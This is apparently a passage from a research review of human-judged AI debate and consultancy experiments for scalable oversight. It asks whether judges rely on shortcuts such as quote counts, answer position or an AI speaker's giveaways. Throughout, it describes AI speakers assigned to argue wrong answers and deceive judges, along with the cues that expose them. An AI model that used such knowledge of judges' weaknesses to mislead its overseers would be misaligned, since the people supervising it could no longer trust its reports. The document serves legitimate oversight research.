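Michael and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that judges can almost never guess the answer from prior knowledge, because the stories are fictional. Each of their judges stated a probability before the speakers began. It was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If the judges' starting probabilities were well calibrated and as far from 50% as those ranges allow, judges forced to choose at that point would have been right up to about 57% of the time. That is close to 60%, given how uncertain the latter figure is.

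The studies also differed in how judges gave their answers. Khan and colleagues did not allow an answer of 50%, so a judge with even a slight leaning had to act on it. Michael and colleagues allowed 50% and scored only the final probability, so a judge gained nothing by examining a vague hunch at the start. The speakers could also see the judge's probability, and some judges may have preferred to look impartial. Someone who would pick the correct answer 55 or 60 times in 100 can sincerely report having no idea, because a leaning that weak is hard to notice in any single case. Reported neutrality is therefore good evidence that judges had no strong opinions, but weak evidence that they could get no clues from the wording. A better check would require both a choice and a probability before the first speech, and score both.

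### When thinking about the writer is part of the task

Michael and colleagues asked judges for the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so a judge who reasons about the writer is following instructions, and on some questions has little other evidence. After each session, the speakers, who had read the story, rated whether the marked answer was right. They called it fully arguable 10% of the time and more wrong than right 3% of the time. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that a judge who knew only the truth about the story would agree with the marked answer about 92.5% of the time. The remaining 7.5 points depend on working out what the writer meant or got wrong.

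But a judge who knows how the dataset was made could just as naturally conclude that the writer was paid to fool hurried readers, so the obvious answer must be wrong. The judge could apply this reasoning to every HARD question without any evidence from the story. It would fail with a deployed system, where the person asking wants to know the answer and nobody has deliberately added a tempting wrong one.

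### Answer position

Test writers also favor certain positions for the correct answer. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) showed that people writing a single four-option question prefer to put the correct answer in one of the two middle positions, by up to three or four to one, and that people answering such a question prefer to look for it there. Writers of whole tests usually balance the positions of the correct answers, which removes most of the pattern.

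Randomising the order of two answers completely removes any bias in where the writer placed the correct one, because each position then has a 50% chance of holding it. Khan and colleagues drew a new order for every transcript. An individual judge can still see a pattern by chance. Over 24 training questions with two options, about 15% of judges would see one position hold the correct answer at least two-thirds of the time. Learning to favour that position would not help them on the test.

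Khan and colleagues found that people had a small position bias with a transcript, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's, and a larger one without it. People may therefore choose by position when they have no better basis for an answer, in which case the no-transcript baseline understates how much they can guess from the wording. For example, if judges chose by position on a quarter of the questions, they would get half of those right, and would need to get 63% of the others right to reach 60% overall.

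### From an available cue to a learned one

Partial-input tests can show that a cue exists, but they don't show that judges learned it. The question-only model was trained on 2,523 QuALITY questions and on RACE. By the earlier rule of thumb, a judge would need about 130 questions with feedback to establish a cue that is right 59% of the time, and the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had about 22. The model may also rely on combinations of words that no person would notice. People, in turn, have knowledge about stories and other people that a small model from 2021 lacked, so a low model score would not show that a dataset is free of cues human judges could use.

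These tests also don't measure how a judge's initial leaning changes once the arguments begin. A judge who leans 55% toward one answer will rarely keep that leaning after seeing a clear quote against it, and the leaning will matter mainly in debates that leave the judge undecided.

The one sign that people got better at QuALITY questions with practice comes from the hurried readers. Their average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were getting feedback on how to defeat them. Pang and colleagues attribute this to new strategies for searching the text, which is plausible because the readers had only 40 seconds and a search box. But over hundreds of questions, the readers also studied the question and options before the text appeared, and they earned 20 cents for every correct answer, so they may also have become better at guessing. Asking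 them to choose an answer before revealing the text, in both the first and last rounds, would have shown whether they had.

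## What records of judges' decisions show about the cues they use

A cue in the questions distorts a result only if judges act on it. Several research teams kept transcripts, notes and explanations from judges, which give some idea of what the judges relied on. The teams collected these records mainly to compare protocols, so the records can suggest that judges followed a cue but rarely prove it.

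### The New York University sessions

Michael and colleagues recruited their 19 participants at New York University. Twelve were undergraduates from the debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The judges were human in all four conditions. The speakers were other participants in two conditions and GPT-4, prompted with example transcripts from the human sessions, in the other two.

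| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quotation per round (characters) | Quotation as share of speakers' text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 362 | 27% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 | 40% |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 127 | 11% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 | 18% |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and remains so (*p* = 0.049) in a model that allows for differences in skill between judges. Neither AI condition differed detectably from the other conditions.

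Many judges had months of debates behind them when they judged their first consultancy, because the group began human debates in February 2023, introduced consultancy in June and added AI speakers in July. This order could have widened or narrowed the ten-point gap. Practice with QuALITY questions would have helped the consultancy judges and made debate look less useful than it is, while unfamiliarity with a lone speaker who might be lying would have hurt them and made debate look more useful. Adjusting for each judge's skill doesn't remove the problem, because the adjustment treats a judge's first and thirtieth sessions alike. A fairer comparison would use only the human debates that took place after consultancy began.

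### The tips judges shared

Participants were already experienced with human debates when the group's regular feedback meetings started, so they mostly discussed consultancy and AI speakers, which were still new to them. Michael and colleagues list the resulting advice by type of session. The table below covers the main tips for judges and adds a likely reason for each, and whether that reason would still hold with different speakers, stories or software.

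| Advice to the judge | Likely reason it helps | General or local |
|---|---|---|
| Push a consultant for plenty of evidence | No opponent will supply it | General, wherever one speaker argues alone |
| Put the case for the other answer to the consultant | The consultant has to find evidence against it, which may expose a lie | General |
| Don't believe speakers just because they engage with you | Liars can be responsive too | General |
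| Ask for the text around a quote | The context may change its meaning | General, if the judge can trust the quotes |
| Look out for quotes unrelated to the argument | The claim may have no support | General |
| Ask for long quotes from the start and end of the story | They reveal the outline of the plot | Local to short stories and this quote limit |
| Distrust an AI speaker that quotes little | The models were poor at defending wrong answers | Local to those models |
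| Ask an AI speaker about the other answer | It often gave itself away | Local to those models |
| Ask an AI speaker to summarise the whole story | Its training might lead it to reveal the correct answer | Local to those models |
| Tell an AI speaker to reply only with quotes or lose the vote | Chatbots tend to follow instructions | Local to chatbots |
| Stop with low confidence if the speakers reveal little | Every extra round costs points | Local to this scoring rule |

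The participants noticed that some cues depended on the speaker. They warned in their notes that asking a human consultant for evidence on the other side "might not work", but wrote that AI speakers asked about the other answer "often give themselves away". Human consultants could also adapt, because they took turns as judges and heard the same advice. One suggestion in the notes was for a dishonest consultant to simply reply that the story contains no evidence for the other answer. GPT-4 learned nothing from these meetings, so a giveaway that judges discovered in July would still have worked in August unless the researchers changed its prompt. Judges therefore have more time to learn the weaknesses of a fixed AI speaker than those of a human opponent, but those lessons may become useless when developers replace the model.

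One published transcript shows a judge using several of these techniques on a human consultant. The consultant was defending the wrong answer to the earlier question about Pashkov and the Cubans, which was that Pashkov wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge asked what a dishonest speaker would cite for the opposite answer, then requested the first and last 500 characters of the story. In reply to the first request, the consultant mentioned the arrest of two Cubans with a cache of arms, which is part of the evidence that Pashkov was using them as scapegoats. But the consultant played it down, and the judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues present this session as one in which consultancy failed to lead the judge to the truth, and it shows that even a general technique for extracting evidence depends on the judge recognising the importance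 of that evidence.

### Why honest AI consultants were harder to judge

Judges were more accurate with dishonest AI consultants (87%) than with honest ones (74%), but the reverse was true with human consultants. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, and judges' overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%. If honest and dishonest human consultants were equally common, these figures imply that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time.

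Judges were somewhat better at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones when the consultants were AIs. They believed 74% of honest AI consultants and 13% of dishonest ones, a gap of 61 percentage points, compared with 48 points for human consultants. They were also more suspicious of AI consultants in general, believing them about 44% of the time, compared with about 64% for humans.

The local tips could explain both. Asking about the other answer may expose a dishonest model but can't clear an honest one, and Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who has caught no lie may still doubt the honest model. Treating sparse quotation as a warning sign could make this worse. AI consultants quoted less than half as much new text per round as human consultants, so a judge who applied this rule strictly would probably reject many honest AI consultants. This is an inference, because the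 published quotation averages don't separate honest from dishonest consultants.

A general distrust of GPT-4 would produce much the same pattern even if judges had learned no cue. The difference between 87% and 74% could also be chance, since it is only about one and a half standard errors if the 76 sessions were split evenly.

Judges also seem to have differed more in AI consultancy than elsewhere. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the additional variance between judges, in log odds, was 2.8 in AI consultancy, 0.6 in AI debate and 0.3 in human consultancy. In this model, a typical judge scores about 86% in both human debate and AI consultancy. If the model's components of judge skill are independent, judges within one standard deviation of typical would score between about 80% and 90% in human debate, but between about 52% and 97% in AI consultancy.

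Perhaps only some judges had learned how to make GPT-4 give itself away. Judges may also have differed in how well they could prompt a chatbot for useful quotes, which is closer to a real skill, though still specific to chatbots. The estimate is rough, since 76 sessions split among 19 people would be only four each. If shared tips mattered, accuracy should have risen after the meetings where judges first heard them, especially among those who had been doing badly.

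Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely among their 21 judges when a consultant defended the wrong answer, but much less in debates or with honest consultants. Accuracy depends more on the judge's own technique when there is no opponent to expose a lie.

The AI consultancy results also show that judges can be fairly accurate and still misplace their confidence. These judges averaged −1.16 on the scoring rule, worse than the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50% and stopping at once. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for some of the loss, but a judge who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence loses only about 0.72 before that penalty. Treating a fallible giveaway as proof would lead to confident mistakes that lower the score heavily, and so would ordinary overconfidence, which judges showed in all four conditions when they reported 90% or more.

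### Quotation as a cue

The platform highlighted quotes in yellow, so judges could easily see how much each speaker had quoted. AI speakers quoted much less than human speakers, and judges rated their evidence slightly lower (2.2 versus 2.5 on a five-point scale). But human consultants quoted more than human debaters, and the judges who heard human consultants were the least accurate of all.

Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need more quotes because there is little reason to trust their unsupported claims, whereas a claim in a debate gains credibility if the opponent fails to refute it. Consultants may also quote more because judges demand it. In the Pashkov consultancy, the judge eventually refused to accept unhighlighted quotations, and the dishonest consultant supplied long passages. Heavy quoting in consultancy may therefore reflect the judge's suspicion more than the consultant's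 honesty.

None of these averages shows whether the speaker with the correct answer quotes more than the opponent in the same debate. The average could be 362 characters whether honest speakers quoted more in every debate or in only half of them.

In the human debate about Pashkov, a judge who simply chose the side that quoted more of the story would have been wrong. Going by the position numbers printed beside each quote, the speaker with the wrong answer revealed about 167 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the speaker with the correct answer about 128. The actual judge chose the correct answer with 99% confidence, explaining that its evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it. The judge also felt that the story was heading for a twist. Noticing uncontested evidence is a general technique, but expecting a twist reflects knowledge of this kind of fiction.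 Michael and colleagues selected the transcript to show a debate that worked, so it can't show how often honest speakers quote less.

Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the study's data as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, but no published analysis appears to show which side quotes more in each debate. Counting the quotes would be straightforward. With 154 human debates, the standard error would be about four percentage points, so a cue with a validity of 60% should be distinguishable from chance.

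Testing whether judges used the cue would be harder. Suppose they were right 90% of the time when the honest side quoted more, but only 70% when it quoted less. They might have favored the side with more quotes, or the honest side might have had more to quote in stories where the evidence was also clearer. The speakers rated the quality of the evidence for each answer after every session, so an analyst could compare debates with similar ratings. If accuracy still depended on which side quoted more, that would be much stronger evidence that judges used the number of quotes as a shortcut.

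After the fourth of ten experiments, 16 of the 21 judges who worked for Khan and colleagues completed a survey, and 13 of them (81%) said they mostly relied on quotes. If none of the other five did, the share would be 62% of all 21 judges. The survey came before the main test, so judges' habits may have changed by then.

In the survey, "relying on quotes" could mean reading them closely, counting them or trusting the mark that showed a quote was verified. No respondents said they usually decided after the first round, which is slight evidence against most judges having made snap decisions. But people can be unaware of what sways them, and the selection of judges may also have affected the answers. Khan and colleagues narrowed an initial group of 30 partly by the quality of their written explanations, which favours people who cite evidence. They also selected for agreement with other judges,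 which can come from a shared shortcut as well as a shared skill.

Relying on what the quotes say is sensible in this setting. When Khan and colleagues tested AI judges, the judges did best with quotes alone, worse with quotes and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. The study gives less reason to rely on the number of quotes. More persuasive AI debaters tended to use more verified quotes, but these averages covered debaters on both sides, so the link between quotation and skill doesn't help a judge tell which of two equally skilled debaters is right.

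### Why error tags miss successful shortcuts

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and tagged each with one or more causes. In 13% of the mistaken debates (three of 24, inferred from the published percentages), the judge had given too much weight to superficial signs of an honest debater's style. A separate tag, applied to two debates, was for judges persuaded by the speaker's rhetoric or style. Much more often, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46% of the mistakes) or the judge had overlooked a clear argument (38%).

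Judges may have used style more often than the tags suggest, because the tags, like the feedback meetings, covered only mistakes. If a style cue was right half the time, three mistakes would suggest that judges used it to settle about six debates. If it was right 80% of the time, they would suggest about 15 debates, and at 90% about 30, or nearly a fifth of all the human debates. When a cue is more reliable, fewer of its uses show up as errors, so researchers get less warning before a change of speakers makes it fail.

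Khan and colleagues examined 161 wrong judgments in the same way. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. This fits the judges' statement that they relied on quotes, but a judge who weighed all the evidence properly would also struggle in those debates. Khan and colleagues had no category for decisions based on superficial style, so they might have counted some of these as inattentiveness, which accounted for 25% of the errors.

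The feedback forms from the New York sessions also cover correct decisions. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked speakers whether the judge had decided for the right reasons, and asked judges to explain the result and guess who the other participants were. Correct verdicts with low ratings for their reasoning would be good cases to check for shortcuts that worked. Accurate guesses about identity could mean that judges recognised speakers from their writing, but participants could also work out who was who from the schedule or the story. Everyone saw the correct answer before filling in the form, which may have made them more generous about the reasoning behind correct verdicts. Asking judges for their reasons before revealing the answer would avoid this.

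### Deferring to the model

In consultancy, judges gain nothing by always believing the speaker, but doing so can work well with an ordinary AI assistant, which usually tries to give the right answer. The assistant's answer is then a cue whose validity equals the assistant's accuracy.

Bowman and colleagues studied this situation with a chat assistant and two sets of four-option questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and the other came from QuALITY. For the QuALITY questions, participants had five minutes to consult the story. Each set had five participants, but the researchers excluded one from each for doing far better unaided than the others. The remaining participants answered 100 questions with the assistant's help, then a different 100 without it.

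| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, and the participants' notes suggest how they might have done this. On exam questions they asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation to see whether the answers stayed the same. On QuALITY they asked for a supporting quote and looked it up in the story. Several of these techniques could help with other models, although repeating a question would not expose a model that is consistently wrong.

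A person using a model can score higher than either would alone, even without being able to spot the model's mistakes. A rough calculation shows that the rule suggested by Recchia and colleagues, to answer when you know and otherwise defer to the model, could be enough to explain the MMLU result. If people guess among four options when they don't know the answer, unaided accuracy of 57.2% implies that they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, their total accuracy is about 76%, almost exactly the observed result. This match doesn't show that participants followed the rule. People may misjudge what they know, and the model may do worse on questions that people find difficult.

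Correct answers went with shorter conversations, and other evidence also supports this explanation. On MMLU, Recchia and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when the participant sent the model no messages, and each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The extended version of their paper reports that in a replication with a stronger model, participants sent an average of 3.6 messages on questions they got right and 5.8 on those they got wrong.

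These patterns fit the deference rule, because people who know the answer don't need a conversation and everyone else can simply ask the model. Longer conversations would then come mainly from people who neither knew the answer nor trusted the model's first reply.

However, harder questions might lead to both longer conversations and more errors. In that case, a judge who carefully evaluated every reply would show the same pattern, and the messages would not be the cause of the errors. The reported tests relate accuracy to conversation length without adjusting for question difficulty. All participants in a group answered the same questions, so the data would allow a better test that compares longer and shorter conversations about the same question. This would remove differences in difficulty between questions, though not differences in what each participant knew.

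Neither the original study nor the replication found a significant relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues think participants could not use the rule there because they lacked time to read the story and so rarely knew the answer themselves. The result also counts somewhat against the difficulty explanation, which should apply to hard questions about stories as well. But the five-minute limit would have cut off long conversations, so this evidence is weak.

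### Experiments on deference

To test conversation with a model more carefully, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants were likely to know the right one. The model's answer, recorded beforehand, was correct on exactly three of each participant's four questions. The researchers also told participants about the questioning strategies that people in Bowman and colleagues' earlier study had found useful.

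Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model alone scored 75%. The borrowed strategies were not enough for participants to outperform the model here, although it is hard to say why because the model and questions had also changed. Short conversations were associated with higher accuracy on MMLU, but not in this experiment. Half of the participants also saw arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less toward the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the other participants' 69%.

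Participants sometimes used their own judgment instead of deferring to the model. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's recorded answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that in 40 of them the participant had drawn out contradictions, combined information from several questions to reach the right answer, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant might simply have agreed with it. But the overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 100 correct answers from the model, so they lost more correct answers by departing from its recorded answers than they gained.

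In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues told all 106 freelancers that the model's answers were right most of the time but not always. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from the same model. They scored 73% and those without suggestions scored 74%, both below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. The model had got 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and subject experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions for those questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer.

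Some freelancers wrote openly that they had deferred to the AI. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, leaned toward the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The instructions had already told participants that the AI was usually correct, so they did not need feedback to learn this cue. Others became more confident because their research found nothing that contradicted the model. That can be reasonable after a search likely to reveal an error, but these participants often lacked the expertise to know where to look.

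## Experiments that vary or remove cues

Transcripts and surveys can suggest that judges used a cue, but a stronger test is to change the cue and see whether verdicts change. Researchers have changed cues many times in human debate experiments, but mostly to make protocols comparable or to try new speakers, not to find out what judges had learned.

### How Khan and colleagues ran their human study

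Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through the annotation company Pareto and paid them $35 an hour. After a week of training on easy questions, each recruit judged 24 hard questions without learning the answers. These questions were about science fiction stories, as in all later experiments. The researchers then cut the group to 21, dropping recruits who were in the bottom quarter for agreement with the others or whose written explanations the researchers rated as low quality.

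The researchers chose the judges by agreement, without using correct answers, because people overseeing a system on hard questions would not have those answers. When the researchers later ranked the recruits by accuracy, the order was much the same. The final 21 judges were therefore probably better than average at these questions.

During training, the screen showed a score meant to reward honest probabilities, but many recruits concluded that they should always give the most confident answer allowed. Khan and colleagues removed the score and had the judges spend an hour or two on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. The game is unrelated to the stories, so it could teach judges about confidence without teaching them which answers tend to be correct.

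The judges made 6,476 judgments, including 2,362 in five weeks of preliminary experiments and 953 in the main test, which used 47 questions over four weeks. Different judges saw the same question under different protocols, and the software generated a new transcript each time. This design balances question difficulty and judge skill across protocols within an experiment.

Each protocol had a static form, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive form, in which the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Debate's lead over consultancy (88% to 78%) was statistically significant in both forms (static *p* = 0.001, interactive *p* = 0.048).

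Judges in the static form only read, so they can't request a longer quote or put the opposing case to a speaker. Debate accuracy was identical in the static and interactive forms. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in the judge's place. If the 953 judgments split evenly among the four conditions, the significance levels imply that debate led consultancy by roughly 11 points in the static form and 7 in the interactive form. Judges who questioned the consultant themselves may therefore have gained four or five points, although this difference could easily be chance. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the questions did not draw out key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

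Khan and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges on the same question. With up to six votes, weighted by confidence, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This is close to the roughly 99% expected from a simple majority of six judges whose errors were completely independent, so most errors in debate were not shared. That counts against a shortcut that regularly misled all the judges on the same questions. But each judge had read a different transcript, so voting also averaged out the speakers' good and bad performances. The result also gives no evidence about whether judges shared a shortcut that pointed to the right answer.

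### Changing the length of arguments

The preliminary experiments varied the speakers, their instructions and the amount of text. The table lists these experiments, the main test and a later experiment on weaker speakers.

| Start date | Questions | Judgments | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | 32 | 567 | GPT-4 speakers, using their first drafts |
| 15 November | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo speakers, using the most persuasive of four drafts |
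| 16 November | 16 | 170 | Instructions that encourage more conflict |
| 24 November | 16 | 336 | Debate only, with drafts revised after criticism |
| 30 November | 32 | 578 | Short or long speeches |
| 7 December | 16 | 318 | Equal total words in debate and consultancy |
| 12 December | 16 | 241 | Interactive protocols only |
| 20 December | 47 | 953 | Main test, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts |
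| 12 January 2024 | 32 | 519 | Weaker speakers |

Static debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% through the main test, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that compared them.

In the length experiment, speeches were either 80–110 or 300–350 words long. Given the overall range, accuracy differed by at most six points between the two versions. Most judges had said in the earlier survey that longer arguments were easier to judge, but the extra text brought no large gain.

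Khan and colleagues equalised the total words in debate and consultancy for the first time. Debate still outperformed consultancy, so the amount of text does not explain all of its advantage.

Neither experiment shows whether judges favour the longer of two speeches, because both debaters always had the same limits. Comparing accuracy before and after limits were enforced gives indirect evidence. The first four experiments had no enforced limit, while the length experiment kept opposing speeches within about 40% of each other in the short version and 17% in the long one. If judges had relied heavily on relative length, and the correct side had usually written more, accuracy should have dropped once limits were enforced, but it stayed in the same range. However, prompts and drafting methods changed at the same time, and GPT-4-Turbo tends to write close to its target length anyway, so there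 may have been little difference in length for judges to notice.

A direct test has to give an advantage to only one side at a time, and to each side equally often. A Brown University project, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, uses this approach to test whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves to the other side. The same group's experiment with rewritten detective-story debates used this design. It found no significant effect of length alone, but its participants had almost no practice. Researchers could test whether practice teaches people to favour length by repeating the experiment with judges who had spent weeks getting feedback on debates where the longer speech was usually right.

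Researchers could also look for such effects in existing debates if the debates were recorded in enough detail. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose storing the ordered speeches, the source and quality of each piece of evidence, and the judge's verdict and reasons together. These records would help an analyst compare debates that differ in length but not in evidence. The comparison would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because a speaker with a strong case may have more to say.

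### Why stable accuracy is only partial evidence

Accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments, but they were too small to rule out a moderate dependence on a particular model, prompt or length. With 150 debates and a true accuracy of 89%, the standard error from chance alone is about 2.6 points, before allowing for differences between questions. The results of two such experiments would have to differ by about seven points to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiments could miss the effect of adding or removing a cue that raised accuracy by four points.

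Each experiment also used new questions, which makes results hard to compare between experiments. Easier questions could have hidden the effect of removing a useful cue, and harder questions could have made a harmless change look harmful. Comparisons between protocols within one experiment avoid this problem.

The same 21 judges took part throughout, averaging about 110 judgments each between the end of selection and the main test. If they were learning a strong cue over these weeks, their accuracy should have risen, but it did not. They had little room to improve, though. People who could read the stories were right 89% of the time on the full set of hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expect a somewhat higher figure on the clearer questions they selected.

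Debate accuracy was lower with the weaker speakers than in any experiment with GPT-4 models. Khan and colleagues had rated speakers by how often AI judges preferred their speeches, giving 141 to the speaker in the main test, 79 to Claude 2.1 and −60 to GPT-3.5. Human judges produced very similar results with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though their ratings were more than twice as far apart as those of Claude 2.1 and the main speaker. People and AI judges apparently differ in what persuades them.

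The fall could mean that the judges had learned how GPT-4 models write when they defend a wrong answer, and that this knowledge was useless with other models. But weaker speakers also provide worse evidence. In Khan and colleagues' analysis of AI debates, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 invented more quotes than GPT-4-Turbo. Even a judge who used no shortcuts would do worse if the correct side failed to find the decisive passage. In the earlier model, a change of speaker can lower both the validity of a cue (*v*) and the share of questions a judge can evaluate (*k*), and these effects cannot be separated using accuracy alone. Testing new judges who had never seen GPT-4 debates would have helped. If they had scored as badly as the experienced judges with the weaker speakers, but worse than them with GPT-4, that would have suggested that the experienced judges had learned something specific to GPT-4.

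### Leaks and safeguards

A leak is a cue to the correct answer that comes from the experimental procedure rather than the argument. Judges can learn to use a leak even if the experimenters never notice it. Research teams have removed several leaks in advance.

**Timing.** Michael and colleagues revealed both debaters' speeches together so that the judge couldn't see which debater took longer to write. This can't help in consultancy, where the judge waits for a single speaker and may notice an unusually long delay.

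Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt apart from the assigned answer. A special prompt for the debater assigned the wrong answer might change its tone in ways that judges could recognise, even if the debater never admitted that its answer was wrong. Such a prompt would also be impossible to use in practice, since nobody would know which debater to give it to.

In some experiments, a critic model read the story and suggested improvements to a speaker's draft, and the speaker then rewrote it. Speakers defending wrong answers were more likely to mention the critique in the finished speech. A judge who spotted this pattern could have relied on it and ignored the debate, so the software rejected any draft containing the word "critique".

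**Concessions.** Criticism also made speakers concede more often, because a critic could ask the speaker defending the wrong answer for evidence that did not exist. Khan and colleagues told the speaker not to concede, repeated its assigned answer before each revision, and allowed it to ignore advice that would damage its case. They also chose prompts by how persuasive the speakers were on both sides, not by judge accuracy, which penalised conceding because a speaker that concedes loses debates.

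Khan and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, showed each judge only one question per story, so judges could not use what they remembered from an earlier question about the same story. This left 200 usable questions for all the human experiments, which helps explain why several of them used only 16.

Safeguards can create new cues. When too few drafts met the word limit, the software cut one short and added a visible note saying so. The note is harmless if both sides overrun equally often, but otherwise it would favour one answer. Instructions to speakers can also direct a judge's attention. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to point out when an opponent gave no direct quotes. Judges could learn from the debaters to treat missing quotes as a warning sign, without any feedback from the experimenters.

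Questions can still contain cues to the answer after leaks in the speeches have been fixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used GPT-4o to screen COVID-19 claims for several properties, including whether their style gave away the answer, and the researchers then reviewed the claims by hand. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements similar in length and detail.

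Carro and colleagues wrote statements on ten topics, including exoplanets, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. For every topic, the true general position is that the achievement is real or that scientists are making progress toward it. The specific statements follow from these positions, so a judge who always chose the answer implying success would be right nearly every time. With feedback, this pattern could become obvious after about four questions, but the participants couldn't discover it this way because each judged only one debate.

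### Should judges learn the correct answers?

Michael and colleagues gave judges feedback throughout, whereas Khan and colleagues stopped after training. Both choices have good arguments behind them.

Giving judges feedback makes sense when an experiment tests how well a protocol works with skilled participants. The case for debate depends on debaters and judges being skilled, and a beginner may fall for a trick that an experienced judge would recognise.

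Khan and colleagues wanted judges who could transfer what they learned from easy questions with known answers to hard questions without known answers. If the experimenters reveal the answers to the hard questions, they reward judges for using any cue that happens to work on those questions, including one that depends on who wrote them. The judges' accuracy would then be a poor predictor of their performance on questions nobody can check. Without feedback, however, judges may keep a bad habit for months.

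The studies don't show that feedback makes judges' confidence more accurate. The New York judges, who had feedback, were overconfident when they reported confidence of 90% or more. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debate, although they had also completed the calibration game. In static debates, these judges reported at least 75% confidence in 65% of cases and were right in 94% of those.

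Judges scored ten points higher in debate than in consultancy both in the New York sessions with human speakers and in Khan and colleagues' main test, which makes it less likely that debate needs continuing feedback to help. With AI speakers, however, the New York judges did no better in debate than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues' first experiment also used GPT-4 without selecting among drafts, but its judges scored at least 86% in debate, higher than in consultancy.

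Feedback and tips may have hidden a gain from debate by helping the New York judges catch AI consultants. But the studies also used different judges, prompts and rules, and neither team gave continuing feedback to some judges while withholding it from others, so the effect of feedback cannot be separated from these other differences. The New York AI results also come from fewer than 90 sessions per protocol.

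### A handful of sessions per judge

The amount of practice judges got in the COVID-19 study falls between a single session and long practice. The researchers selected 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, and matched each with at most 15 claims. For each claim, participants rated it as true or false, questioned one or two GPT-4o speakers over three rounds, and rated it again. The judges completed 448 consultancies, an average of 6.6 each. The researchers then chose 51 of these judges, partly for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, to judge 448 debates, an average of 8.8 each.

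The published procedure ends with the judge explaining the final verdict, and no step tells the judge whether that verdict was right. Even with feedback, 15 cases would be enough to establish a cue only if it were right at least about 76% of the time. Judges are therefore unlikely to have relied much on learned shortcuts. They could still carry facts from one claim about the pandemic to another, which QuALITY experiments prevent by allowing only one question per story.

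Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Judges always did consultancy first, and only selected judges continued to debate, so practice and selection could account for some of debate's ten-point lead. The debate judges' initial ratings were only 1.8 points more accurate, which suggests that practice and selection made little difference to unaided judgment. But judges could have become better at questioning AI speakers or noticing weak arguments without learning more about COVID-19. Randomising the order of the protocols and keeping all the judges would have removed this uncertainty.

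These judges also readily trusted a lone speaker. By the published counts, they ended up agreeing with about 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. In the New York study, dishonest human consultants persuaded judges only 40% of the time. The lower rate may reflect the New York judges' practice and feedback, but the studies also differed in their topics, speakers and judges.

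### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues eliminated learning across sessions. They recruited people online, asked each about a general belief about a technology, and then had them choose between two specific statements about it. One group then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. A separate group questioned a single consultant instead.

| Group | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
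|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% |

The debate group's improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), with 19 people correcting a wrong answer and only four abandoning a right one. The changes in the consultancy group nearly cancelled out, but consultancy raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than in debate.

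The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. It may have started lower partly because 51% of its members held the true general belief, compared with 60% of the consultancy group. Final accuracy differed by about nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight, so the final scores do not establish that debate is better. An accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is also not clearly better than guessing.

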